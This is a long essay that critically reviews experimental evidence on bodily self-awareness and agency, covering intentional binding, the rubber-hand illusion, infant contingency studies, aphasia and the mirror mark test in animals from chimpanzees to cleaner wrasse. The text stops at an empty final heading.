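*The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* (2022) reports that when people touched themselves while someone else was tickling them, the tickling felt less ticklish and they took longer to laugh or cry out. This raises a further difficulty, because a precise prediction of one's own touch should cancel only that touch. The paper suggests that touching oneself inhibits the sense of touch more generally.

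Under either explanation, a nervous system can treat self-produced touch differently without any thought about who produced it. The participants reported their sensations in words, but a report like "That tickled less" is about the touch and doesn't show that they were aware of themselves as its cause.

### The sense of agency

When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient feels that the moving arm is hers, which is called a sense of ownership. But she doesn't feel that she is causing the movement, so she lacks a sense of agency.

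According to the comparator model, the sense of agency arises when the sensory effects of a movement match what the brain predicted. Bermúdez contrasts this with retrospective models, in which the brain infers afterwards that the person acted, because what happened fits what she intended. He thinks the retrospective models arguably have better support. Other researchers combine the two. The comparator model has also influenced explanations of delusions of control, in which people feel that someone else is moving their body.

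Bermúdez describes an experiment by Farrer and colleagues that tests how people judge who is acting. Participants wore a glove and tapped two fingers alternately while watching a video of their hand, delayed by 800 or 1,000 milliseconds. The researchers told them, falsely, that the video would sometimes switch to someone else's hand, and asked them to press a button to show whose hand they were seeing. Over 150 seconds, participants changed their minds several times.

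The comparator model alone doesn't easily explain this, because the constant delay should have produced a constant mismatch. Bermúdez suggests that the delay made it hard for people to see whether their own movements were keeping the rhythm. They had also heard that another hand would appear, which gave them a reason to look for one. The experiment shows that people's judgements of agency can be wrong even when they are acting throughout. But deciding "That is my hand" requires a concept of oneself, so the experiment can't show whether a simpler sense of agency underlies these judgements.

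### Does intentional binding measure agency?

In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues introduced a test that asks people to judge when events happened rather than who acted. A participant watches a pointer move around a clock and presses a key, then hears a tone about 250 milliseconds later. She then says where the pointer was when she pressed the key or when the tone sounded. On other trials, she only presses the key or only hears the tone.

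As *Decoding time from space* explains, people usually report a key press as later when a tone follows it, and a tone as earlier when it follows a key press. Suppose a woman judges both times correctly when each event occurs alone. When the tone follows the press by 250 milliseconds, she reports the press 10 milliseconds late and the tone 40 milliseconds early. The gap seems to last 250 − 10 − 40 = 200 milliseconds, so the binding effect is the missing 50 milliseconds.

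Haggard's team tested healthy adults aged 25 to 54 and compared voluntary movements with movements triggered from outside. Voluntary movements produced more binding, according to the review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026). Many researchers therefore adopted binding as a measure of an implicit sense of agency.

*The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) calls this a misinterpretation. It also warns against the simpler mistake of treating any underestimate as evidence of binding. Someone who judges a gap of 250 milliseconds to be 200 might also underestimate the gap between two events she had nothing to do with, so researchers have to compare her judgement with a suitable baseline.

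There is also evidence that binding does not always match reported agency. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) found that binding became weaker as people learned a task. People who perform better generally report a stronger sense of agency, so if binding measured agency, it should have become stronger as they gained control. An earlier comparison by Dewey and Knoblich also found that binding and direct reports do not necessarily measure the same thing.

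Binding typically follows voluntary actions and not passive movements, as *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* (2025) notes. This suggests that something about acting affects perceived time. But a motor command could bring the perceived times of the action and the tone closer together even if the person had no sense of having caused the tone. Binding may therefore be an effect of acting that doesn't show any awareness of acting.

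### The rubber hand

Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen introduced the rubber-hand illusion in 1998. *The curious transference of sensations in the ‘mismatched-palm’ rubber hand illusion* (Christos, Mulholland and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A participant rests her left hand on a table, out of sight, and looks at a rubber left hand in front of her. The experimenter touches both hands at the same time. Most participants feel the touch on the rubber hand, and the hand seems to be their own. In the usual control condition, the experimenter touches the two hands at different times.

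Not everyone experiences the illusion. *After a Hand Was Lent* (2025) allowed for 10 to 40 per cent of people not responding. *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception* (2026) recruited 34 people but kept only the 30 who could experience it. Its results can help explain how the illusion works in people who have it, but not how common it is.

The rubber hand illusion is usually explained by the brain treating the touch a person sees and the touch she feels as one event because they coincide. Lush and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, suggested that expectation also plays a part. Among 353 people, those who responded more strongly to hypnotic suggestion tended to report a stronger illusion. Lush and colleagues think some participants work out what the experimenter expects and unintentionally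 produce the experience in themselves.

The control condition, in which the two hands are touched at different times, doesn't rule this out, because participants can guess that only touching them together is supposed to produce the illusion. *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* (2021) argues that the problem also affects indirect measures, such as the common test of whether people's judgments of where their hidden hand is shift towards the rubber one.

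In *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data and rejected the conclusion. Slater and Ehrsson (2022) used data from the same 353 participants to argue, in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, that combining sight and touch matters more than suggestibility. Lush and Seth (2022) maintain in *Reply to: No specific relationship* that expectation probably explains the reports at least in part. These positions are compatible if both factors contribute, and a correlation with suggestibility can't by itself show how much each contributes.

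Even if sight and touch account for nearly all of the rubber hand illusion, the illusion doesn't show that people normally have a separate feeling of ownership. A participant who feels a touch where she sees the rubber hand might judge that the hand is hers without having such a feeling, as Bermúdez would expect. Agreeing with a statement such as "The rubber hand was mine" could express either the judgement or the feeling.

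The participant's mistake also resembles that of Wittgenstein's injured man, who took his neighbour's arm for his own. She is wrong about which hand is hers but not about who feels the touch, so the illusion doesn't undermine the immunity of "I feel a touch".

### Acting without feeling one's limbs

Ian Waterman was 19 when an illness destroyed the nerve fibres that had carried touch and proprioception from his body below the neck, a loss known as deafferentation. The nerves to his muscles still worked, but at first he couldn't control his movements. Over many months he taught himself to sit, stand and walk by watching his limbs and concentrating on each movement. He is liable to fall if the lights go out while he is standing.

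Waterman can act intentionally without normal proprioception, so agency doesn't require it. But he needs information about where his limbs are, which he gets by looking. In the dark, his brain can still send motor commands, but they aren't enough to keep him standing.

Waterman can see other people's hands as easily as his own, whereas proprioception informs a person only about their own body. A sense can therefore guide action even if it also informs us about other people. Waterman still has to connect what he sees with the limbs he can move. One clue could be that his own hand moves when he tries to move it, and comparing his command with what he sees could supply this clue without his having to think about himself.

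Waterman's case is harder to reconcile with the view in Howe's *Having a Body and Having a Perspective* (2019) that a person's body is what it is because of her proprioceptive awareness of it. His legs seem to be as much his as anyone's, and he walks on them. A defender of this view could say that he now uses his legs more like tools, but would then have to explain why they still belong to him in a way that a walking stick doesn't.

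Waterman had moved normally for 19 years before his illness, and he relearned to move by thinking about what he was doing. His recovery doesn't show that an infant who had never felt her limbs could learn to control them by sight.

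## Infants, and adults who have lost language

A newborn has no words, so any self-awareness she has can't depend on them. Bermúdez thinks she is aware of herself as soon as she begins to perceive, because perceiving gives her information about herself. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, he says that infants are "born into the first-person perspective".

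Infants can't say what they are aware of, so psychologists measure where they turn, what they look at and how much they kick. The results usually allow a rich reading, in which the infant is aware of herself, and a lean one, in which she only detects a contingency. A contingency is a regular relation between two events, such as a kick and the movement of a toy.

### A touch on the cheek

When something touches a newborn's cheek, she often turns towards it with her mouth open, a response called rooting. In *Differential Rooting Response by Neonates*, Rochat and Hespos (1997) compared how often infants rooted when their own hand happened to touch their cheek and when an experimenter's finger did. Five newborns rooted more to the experimenter's finger, but 11 four-week-olds rooted more to their own hand. Rochat and Hespos concluded that infants have an inborn ability to tell their own touch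 from someone else's, and that learning and new goals might explain the reversal.

On the lean reading, touching herself and being touched feel different to a newborn. When she touches her own cheek, she feels the contact in both her hand and her cheek, and her brain has also sent a command to move the hand. Her nervous system could respond differently to one sensation of contact than to two without representing whose hand it was, much as adults' brains weaken the feeling of self-produced touch.

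Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, tested 27 preterm infants about a month after birth. They expected the infants to root more when someone else touched their faces than when their own hands did. Instead, the infants showed more mouth opening and tongue movement in response to their own touch (36% of the time, against 25% for someone else's). The researchers still took this as a sign of implicit self-awareness, but the hypothesis is hard to test if a difference in either direction counts as support.

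The comparison also has a more basic problem, which is that the two kinds of touch differed. A paediatrician guided each infant's hand to the corner of her mouth and slid it along her cheek, but in the other condition touched her lightly five times with a fingertip. The infants may have responded to the kind of touch and not to whose hand it was. The researchers also enlarged their sample after a borderline result with the first 19 infants, which makes a false positive more likely.

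Even a reliable difference at birth need not be inborn. *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior* reports that infants touch themselves in much the same way just before and just after birth. *A Naturalistic Observation of Spontaneous Touches to the Body and Environment* (DiMercurio, Connell and colleagues, 2018) followed four infants from the age of three weeks. In most five-minute sessions, the infants touched their bodies or the floor up to 200 times. A four-week-old has therefore had many chances to learn what her own touch feels like.

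### Watching one's own legs

In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) sat infants in front of two screens for four minutes. One screen showed the infant's own legs live, and the other showed a recording. In all but the first experiment, a bib and tray hid the infant's legs from direct view.

| Infants | Recording | Direct view of legs | Share of looking time spent on recording |
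|---|---|---|---|
| 20 five-month-olds | Another infant's legs | Yes | 65% |
| 20 five-month-olds | Another infant's legs | No | 66% |
| 20 five-month-olds | Own legs, filmed shortly before | No | 69% |
| 29 three-month-olds | Another infant's legs | No | 47% |

The third experiment is the most informative because both screens showed the same legs in the same clothes, so the infants couldn't tell the two pictures apart by appearance. They must have compared how their legs felt as they moved with how the legs on the screen moved. They may have preferred the recording because the live picture only repeated what they could already feel.

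The three-month-olds showed no overall preference, but 14 of them spent less than 40% of their looking time on the recording and 12 spent more than 60%. Bahrick and Watson suggest that infants of this age are shifting their interest from themselves to other people, though they admit that some infants may simply have preferred one side.

Watson had proposed that infants treat whatever moves exactly as they do as themselves, and whatever responds less exactly as something else. A baby who waves sees her hand move at once, whereas her father waves back a moment later and in his own way. But an infant could sort what she sees like this without taking either group to be *herself*. Bahrick and Watson say that their results can't show whether infants perceive the legs as their own.

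It would be more revealing if an infant saw a sticker on a live image of her leg and reached for her own leg, because she would be using the match between the two to learn something new about her body. In the best-known test of this kind, a child has to use a mirror to find a mark on her face. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children usually begin to pass this test between 18 and 24 months.

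### Swaying in a moving room

In 1974, David Lee and Eric Aronson tested infants who had recently learned to stand. Each infant stood in a small room whose walls could move while the floor stayed still. When the wall in front came towards them, many swayed or fell backwards. An approaching wall produces the same optic flow as swaying forwards, so the infants corrected a movement they hadn't made.

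On the rich reading, the infant sees herself swaying. But the optic flow might adjust her balance automatically, regardless of what she wants. By Hurley's standard, the information in the optic flow would then not belong to the infant as a whole. To support the rich reading, researchers would need to show that an infant can use the same information for another purpose, such as deciding whether to let go of a rail.

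### A touch on someone else's face

In *Body Perception in Newborns*, Filippetti, Johnson and colleagues (2013) showed 40 newborns, aged 12 to 103 hours, a video of a paintbrush stroking another baby's cheek. An experimenter stroked the newborn's own cheek either at the same time or five seconds later. Twenty newborns saw the face upright, and they looked for an average of 55 seconds when the strokes matched and 39 seconds when they were delayed. The other 20 saw the face upside down and looked for 41 and 46 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

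The procedure resembles the rubber-hand illusion, but newborns can't report whether the face seems to be theirs, and Filippetti and colleagues say they don't know whether the newborns took it to be their own. The infants may have found the matching strokes interesting without connecting the face with themselves. Greater attention to upright faces might explain why they noticed the match only in the upright face. But they looked at the upright and inverted faces for similar lengths of time overall, so the explanation would have to involve how they processed the face, not just how long they looked.

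Strokes made by hand are never perfectly synchronized, which matters if perfect timing is supposed to distinguish the self from others. *Self or (M)other?*, which used similar strokes with older infants, argues that small timing errors don't matter. It cites evidence that children as old as nine can perceive a sight and a touch 1.2 seconds apart as simultaneous. But if infants are equally tolerant, a father who smiles back within a second might also seem to his daughter to be perfectly synchronized with her, and timing alone would be a poor way for her to tell herself from him.

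### Making a mobile move

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have tied a ribbon from an infant's foot to a mobile above her cot, so that the mobile moves when she kicks. Infants of two or three months soon kick more. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, measured this effect in 16 infants aged three to four months. When an experimenter moved the mobile, the infants moved their feet 34% less than before. Once a ribbon connected one foot to the mobile, that foot moved an average of 6.4 metres in the first minute and 10.1 metres in each infant's most active minute. After the researchers removed the ribbon, that foot still moved about 10.3 metres per minute.

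Sloan and colleagues conclude that the infants discovered they could make things happen, and write of the emergence of "conscious agency". They think reward can't explain the kicking, because the infants moved less when the experimenter moved the mobile. But a reward strengthens whatever the infant was doing just before it, and the experimenter deliberately didn't coordinate the mobile with the infant's movements. An infant might keep still to watch the mobile when someone else moves it, but learn through reward to kick when kicking moves it. Using the most active minute also exaggerates the increase, since any infant whose activity varies will have some minute above her average.

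*Infants and Mobiles* (Xu and Triesch, 2026) describes earlier simulations by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues in which a "babybot" kicked more only because its program treated the mobile's movement as a reward. Increased kicking therefore doesn't by itself show a sense of agency. Researchers have looked instead for an extinction burst, a brief increase in kicking after the mobile stops responding, which could be an attempt to regain control.

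The evidence for this interpretation is mixed. In a study of brain activity in infants aged 3 to 4.5 months, only those whose brains responded to the missing effect as unexpected showed a clear burst of movement in the limb that had produced the effect. But *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) notes that studies don't consistently find this burst. In *Infants in Control*, Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) note that the extra kicking in one study was not specific to the connected leg, so it may have expressed frustration.

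*Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used infants' voices instead of their legs. Thirty infants aged five to six months were given a toy monkey that repeated their sounds, and they made more and more sounds over three minutes. When the monkey went silent, their sounds seemed to increase and then decrease, but the pattern was not statistically significant. Another 25 infants didn't complete the procedure or make any sounds during the learning phase, so the 30 who remained may not be typical.

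Even a reliable burst would not settle the matter, because Xu and Triesch's own model produces one. For each of four limbs, the model learns how the mobile moves when the limb moves and when it stays still. It then measures how much difference an action *a* makes to the mobile's movement *m*:

C(m | a) = W₂(p(m | a), p(m))

Here p(m | a) is the distribution of the mobile's movements given the action, p(m) is the distribution regardless of the action, and W₂ measures the distance between them. If the left leg moves the mobile, that leg's score is high, and the model moves it more often. The score for an unconnected arm stays near zero. When a kick suddenly has no effect, the model treats this as a surprise and temporarily kicks more. The model tracks four limbs but has no representation of their owner. This shows that such a burst of kicking doesn't require self-representation, but not that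 infants learn in the same way.

Older infants seem to predict the result of a successful movement as well as repeat it. In *Infants Display Anticipatory Gaze During a Motor Contingency Paradigm*, a robot clapped when infants aged six to nine months moved their right leg. Those who learned this tended to look at the robot about a third of a second before it moved. They could have predicted the clap by learning only that it follows a leg movement, without representing the movement as their own.

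Bednarski and colleagues tested whether infants can adjust where they look. They showed 45 infants aged 6 to 10 months a picture with two objects in opposite corners, then covered it. Wherever an infant looked, a small part of the cover disappeared. The infants looked more at the corners with the objects, and when the objects were in the other two corners, they looked more at those instead. The researchers take this as evidence that infants control their gaze, but not that they have a sense of controlling it. An infant might also look at a corner just because she remembers seeing an object there.

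An infant would provide stronger evidence if she treated effects she caused differently from identical effects someone else caused. Suppose an experimenter sometimes moved the infant's leg, with the same effect on the mobile. If she later tried to restart the mobile only after kicks she had made herself, she would be distinguishing her own actions from movements the experimenter had made with her leg. If an older infant held out her foot to have the ribbon tied back on, she would also be using what she had learned in a new way.

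### Do newborns imitate faces?

In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. In 1983 they reported similar behaviour in newborns. An infant can't see her own face, so to copy a gesture she would have to match what she sees with what she feels. In 1985, Bahrick and Watson called this imitation the strongest evidence to date that infants use proprioception. In *The Earliest Sense of Self and Others* (1996), Gallagher and Meltzoff argued from it that newborns already have a primitive sense of their own bodies.

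The evidence no longer supports so much confidence that newborns imitate. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks. An experimenter showed them nine gestures, facial expressions and sounds, and two moving objects. The infants were just as likely to stick out their tongues after seeing other things as after seeing someone do it. This behavior could look like imitation in studies with too few comparisons. Susan Jones had already found that flashing lights and music could make young infants stick out their tongues.

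Meltzoff and colleagues replied in 2018 that the procedure was unsuitable for newborns, and that a reanalysis of the same data showed imitation of tongue protrusion. *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* (Davis and colleagues, 2021) combined 336 results and found a moderately large average effect. But the results varied greatly, and which research group had run a study predicted the outcome better than any of the 13 differences in method that Davis and colleagues examined. They conclude that either some groups use an effective method nobody has identified, or flexible choices in research have made an effect appear where there is none.

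Some philosophers have argued for an inborn bodily self on the grounds that newborns imitate others, but that finding may be false. Even if newborns do copy one gesture, it doesn't follow that they represent a face as *theirs*. The results of the study of newborns watching a stroked face are also uncertain, because each group had only 20 infants.

### How other people might make the difference

Musholt can accept all the infant results without concluding that infants represent themselves. In *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, she distinguishes having a perspective from being aware of having one, and attributes that awareness to our being social. Her *Self-Consciousness and Intersubjectivity* (2012) describes how information about oneself and others, at first implicit in social interaction, gradually becomes explicit.

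When a baby and her father are both looking at a toy dog, she doesn't need to represent who sees it. If he can't see it, keeping track of the difference between their views gives her a reason to represent her own as one among others. Infants begin to share attention to objects with adults towards the end of their first year. Moll and Tomasello (2006), in *Level 1 Perspective-Taking at 24 Months of Age*, found that two-year-olds could help an adult who was searching for a toy by choosing the one she couldn't see, though the child could see both. Eighteen-month-olds did not reliably do this. At around four, children can usually say that another person has a false belief.

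This order fits Musholt's account, but it doesn't show that contrasting oneself with others *produces* self-representation. According to simulation theory, children understand other people by working out what they themselves would think or do, so a child would need some grasp of her own mind before she could understand her father's. Musholt could reply that the two abilities develop together. If her account is right, improving children's ability to take other people's perspectives should also improve their self-representation.

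Two-year-olds may also be able to take someone else's perspective without representing themselves. Like the woman who passes a cup to a child, they could mark only the other person's perspective, representing one toy as "hidden from her" and the other simply as "there". Embarrassment is better evidence that they represent themselves. Touraton and colleagues note that by the age of two, children can be embarrassed in front of a mirror, which suggests that they think of themselves as something other people can look at.

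Studies reviewed by Diprossimo and colleagues suggest that parents matter much earlier. Infants whose mothers responded more consistently to their sounds made more attempts to engage an adult who had stopped responding. These infants may have learned to expect an answer, which they could do without contrasting two points of view. Most children have begun to talk by the age at which there is good evidence that they make this contrast, so it is hard to tell whether language or social interaction explains the ability.

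### Thinking after losing grammar

Adults with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, help to separate the two. *Evidence for Cognition without Grammar* (Varley and Siegal, 2000) describes a man, S.A., who could no longer produce or understand sentences but still understood many single words. He could still work out what might have caused an event, and when he knew what was in a container, he could identify what another person would wrongly believe was inside.

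Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but Numerate*, tested S.A. and two other men, who did no better than chance at distinguishing sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man". But the men could tell 5 − 10 from 10 − 5, and could solve calculations with brackets. Fedorenko and Varley review such cases in *Language and Thought Are Not the Same Thing* (2016) and report that many people with almost no language can still solve logic problems, find their way around and think about what others are thinking.

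Some kinds of reasoning survive the loss of language better than others. Baldo and colleagues (2005), in *Is Problem Solving Dependent on Language?*, gave stroke patients a card-sorting task that required them to discover a rule and replace it when it stopped working. Patients with worse language generally did worse. Healthy people also did worse when they had to repeat a word aloud, which interferes with talking to oneself. Damage to neighbouring parts of the brain could explain the patients' difficulties but not the healthy group's. Inner speech therefore seems to help with some kinds of planning, even if people can plan without it.

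None of these tasks directly tests self-awareness. But to predict another person's mistake, S.A. had to keep what he knew separate from what that person believed. If Musholt is right that this contrast involves representing one's own perspective, S.A. could still represent his without grammar. In everyday life, many people with aphasia who speak only with great effort also notice their own errors and become frustrated, which suggests that they know *they* are the ones failing.

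The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who lost her inner speech after a stroke, described a weaker sense of being an individual. The psychologist Alain Morin argued in 2009 that losing inner speech had impaired her self-awareness. But the stroke affected more than her language, and she described the experience after recovering. Her case suggests that inner speech might support some forms of reflection, but it doesn't show that self-awareness ends without it.

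All these adults had used language for decades, and it may have given them abilities that remained after they lost it. A child who never acquired language might not develop those abilities.

### Growing up without a shared language

Some deaf people grow up without access to a sign language and communicate with their families through invented gestures called homesign. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, found that adult homesigners in Nicaragua failed tests of false belief despite a lifetime of watching people interact. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, studied deaf Nicaraguans who had learned an early form of a new sign language, which had few signs for mental states. As adults, they did poorly on a false-belief test that used little language. About two years later,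 they had learned more signs for mental states and did better.

Watching and interacting with others therefore doesn't seem to be enough for this kind of understanding, and conversation about what people think may be important. This is a problem for Musholt if representing oneself requires understanding false beliefs, but not if simpler contrasts are enough, such as knowing that someone else can't see what one sees. Homesigners do have a means of communication, since homesign has some of the structure of a language. Their failure on these tests shows that they have difficulty reasoning about beliefs, but gives no reason to think they are unaware of themselves.

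## Experiments on self-awareness in animals

The homesigners in Nicaragua grew up without a shared language, but they belong to a species that has language. Animals can provide clearer evidence of whether self-awareness needs language, if experimenters can find a behavior that only self-aware animals would show. Since 1970, most experimenters have used a mirror to look for such behavior.

### Gallup's mark test

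The psychologist Gordon Gallup left young chimpanzees alone with a full-length mirror for ten days. *Simian Selves* (2026) reports that he tested four, all born in the wild. At first they bobbed and made threats, as if they had met a stranger. After two or three days they began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see and to pick food from between their teeth.

In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), Gallup recalls worrying that other researchers would not trust his impression that chimpanzees familiar with mirrors recognized themselves. He therefore anaesthetized each chimpanzee and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. The dye had no smell, and he had tried it on his own skin to make sure it caused no sensation. After the animals woke, he counted how often they touched the marks without a mirror, then brought the mirror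 back. They touched the marks more than 25 times as often with the mirror present, and some smelled the fingers they had used. Marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored the dye and treated the reflection as another chimpanzee.

Gallup called this "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form" (quoted in Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror*). Macaques failed the same test after three weeks with a mirror, and one failed even after 2,400 hours over five months. But macaques can learn to turn round and take food they see in a mirror, so they understand something about reflections.

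Cecilia Heyes objected in 1994 that the anaesthetic might explain the result, since chimpanzees would touch their faces more as it wore off. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, in *The Mirror Test*, reply that most researchers wait until the animals have fully recovered. They also cite an experiment in which chimpanzees touched the marked eyebrow and ear almost exclusively, and lost interest soon after the mirror appeared. If the anaesthetic were the cause, touching should have increased gradually, and on the unmarked side too.

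Beulah Amsterdam independently devised a similar test for children, in which she put rouge on the child's nose. About 65% of two-year-olds passed. Younger infants often smile at the reflection as if it were a playmate. But failing at first doesn't show that someone lacks self-awareness. Gallup notes that people who gain normal sight through surgery also respond initially as if the mirror showed another person, and many of these patients could already say "I".

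### Elephants, magpies and other disputed cases

Orangutans and bonobos have also passed the mirror test, while the results for gorillas are mixed. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) suggest in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* that gorillas fail because they avoid looking at each other's faces. Koko, a gorilla raised by humans, did not have this habit and passed. Gallup and colleagues reply that when researchers set two mirrors at an angle that made eye contact impossible, animals of species that usually fail still didn't inspect themselves.

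In 2006, one of three Asian elephants passed the mirror test by touching a mark on her head with her trunk. Two years later, two of five magpies tried to remove a coloured sticker from their throats. When Manuel Soler and colleagues repeated the magpie experiment in 2020, they found no evidence of self-recognition. Low pass rates alone don't discredit these results, since only about 40% of 97 chimpanzees have passed. But with only three or five animals, it is hard to tell self-recognition from an accidental touch. Gallup and James Anderson therefore require positive results from repeated studies, a reasonable number of successful animals, and controls that exclude other explanations.

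By that standard, the newest claim for a mammal is weak. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) analysed videos of four belugas filmed at a New York aquarium in 2001. Trainers used black lipstick to mark the two that had behaved in ways that looked self-directed, such as blowing bubbles and biting them in front of the mirror. In one test, a whale called Natasha kept the mark behind her right ear turned towards the mirror for 187 of the 220 seconds she spent there, compared with 8 of 23 seconds before she was marked that day. But this was the only one of her 13 analysable tests that she passed, and her daughter passed none of 15, so the one pass could be chance.

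A negative result is also more convincing if the animals care about the mark. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, set up a mirror where wild baboons in Namibia came to drink. About a month later, the researchers began shining a spot of light on the animals with a laser pointer. When the spot was on a hand or foot, the baboons touched it in 64% of 123 tests. When it was on the face and visible only in the mirror, they touched it in one of 135 tests on 51 baboons. Lack of interest in the spot therefore can't easily explain their failure, though interest in the mirror might have distracted them. The researchers also saw baboons startle at the reflection of a dominant animal approaching and look over their shoulders to check.

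Macaques passed the mark test after researchers trained them to connect what they saw in a mirror with what they felt on their skin. Without further training, they also used mirrors to groom under their chins and inspect their genitals. Pigeons in an earlier experiment learned to peck at marks on their bodies but didn't go on to preen in front of the mirror, so they had learned only the correct response to one test. The macaques' wider use of mirrors suggests that untrained macaques have some awareness of their bodies but lack a particular connection between sight and touch.

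### A fish that scrapes its throat

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues injected brown plastic under the throat skin of four wrasses. The mark looked like a parasite, and the fish could see it only in a mirror. Three of the four scraped their throats on the floor or a rock after swimming up to the mirror. Wrasses bite parasites they see on other fish. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* explains that a fish that bit the mirror would therefore have failed the test.

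The primatologist Frans de Waal objected in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* that seeing this behaviour as self-inspection takes a generous interpretation. He, Gallup and Anderson also suspected that the fish could feel the plastic. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) replied with new experiments in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*.

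| What the researchers did | Fish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injected a brown mark and compared behaviour with and without a mirror | 14 | All scraped their throats with the mirror, none without it |
| Injected green and blue marks and provided a mirror | 6 | None scraped, though all six scraped a brown mark |
| Injected the brown mark about 3 mm deep | 6 | They scraped about equally often with and without a mirror |
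| Let marked fish see each other through glass | 6 | None scraped |
| Moved the mirror to the other end of the tank | 6 | None attacked the reflection again |
| Marked fish that had never seen a mirror, then provided one | 9 | Five scraped within two hours, but less often than experienced fish |

The deep injections show that wrasse scrape a mark they can feel even without a mirror. The shallow mark probably caused no pain or itch, since none of the 14 fish scraped it without a mirror. A fish might still feel it faintly and scrape only when it also sees something like a parasite. But fish with the plastic in their own throats did not scrape when they could see a brown mark on a neighbour. They seem to have needed to see the mark on an image that moved as they did.

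The results from fish that had never seen a mirror are more troublesome. Gallup and Anderson's criterion was that such animals should not pass, and Kohda and colleagues expected little or no scraping. They pointed out that these fish scraped less often, but acknowledged that sceptics would count the result against their conclusion. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked another nine fish before they had ever seen a mirror, and six scraped within two hours. This time they concluded that the fish must already have had a sense of self, because associative learning would have taken longer.

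The change of interpretation needs independent support, and Sogawa and colleagues offer some. Their fish went through the same stages in order. Most first attacked the reflection, then all repeatedly approached it and watched it as they moved, and those that scraped did so only after this second stage had ended. The order suggests that they learned how the image related to their movements before they used it. It doesn't show that they were aware of themselves beforehand, since an animal may also learn such a relation quickly. A fish can make hundreds of movements in front of a mirror in two hours, and each is another example of the relation.

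Photographs provide stronger evidence than mirrors because they don't move. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* reports that wrasse without mirror experience attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers alike. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, wrasse were much less aggressive towards their own photograph after passing the mark test. In composite pictures, they attacked a stranger's face on their own body but not their own face on a stranger's body. Unmarked fish that had used a mirror also scraped their own throats when shown a photograph of themselves with a brown mark added to the throat, but not when the photograph was of a stranger with the same mark.

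These fish had nothing on their throats. They seem to have taken false information from a picture and applied it to their own bodies, much as a monkey might search its own back after seeing a burr on another monkey's. Although the fish were not wrong about who was in the photograph, their mistake is hard to explain unless something in them linked that face to their own throats.

### What passing shows

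Kohda and colleagues conclude from the photographs that wrasse have a mental image of themselves, and therefore have what the psychologist Alain Morin calls private self-awareness. Morin uses the term for awareness of one's own emotions, perceptions and goals, as opposed to one's visible appearance and behaviour. But private self-awareness doesn't follow from having an image of one's face. A face is part of one's visible appearance, and a fish could recognize its own face without knowing anything about its own perceptions.

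Ahmad and colleagues describe Robert Mitchell's more modest explanation. An animal could pass the mark test if it understood that things in the mirror correspond to things outside it, and could match the sight of a moving body to the feeling of its own movements. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accepts that chimpanzees and infants who pass the test map the image to their own bodies, but asks whether they are also aware of themselves as subjects with a distinctive perspective.

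This mapping already goes beyond what a fuel gauge does. The marked face in the mirror could have been any chimpanzee's, but the chimpanzee treats the mark as being on its own face. Oedipus failed to make this kind of connection when he heard about the slayer of Laius and didn't realize that he was the slayer. Passing the test therefore gives some reason to think that an animal represents its body as its own, although it may not represent itself as something that sees and thinks.

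The mirror test is much less informative about pre-reflective self-consciousness. An animal that recognizes itself in a mirror identifies an image as its own, and it could get this wrong if another animal behind clear glass copied its every move. Pre-reflective self-consciousness, as phenomenologists describe it, involves no such identification, so an animal could have it and still fail every mirror test.

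Gallup and colleagues think an animal that passes the mirror test must already have a sense of self, because otherwise it couldn't know whom it was seeing. Shoemaker's example of the man in the red scarf supports part of this argument, since nobody can learn everything about himself by first identifying someone as himself. To recognize itself, a chimpanzee needs information about its own movements that it doesn't get from the mirror. But the feeling of moving, or a copy of its motor commands, could supply this information without including an awareness of itself as the one moving.

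They also argue that self-aware animals can use their own experience to understand other minds, and note that children begin to show embarrassment and use personal pronouns only after they recognize themselves. But these abilities could simply develop at around the same age. The wrasse's success in the mirror test makes it riskier to infer an understanding of other minds from self-recognition, and Kohda and colleagues themselves say that passing doesn't imply an understanding of other minds or of death.

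### When the body is in the way

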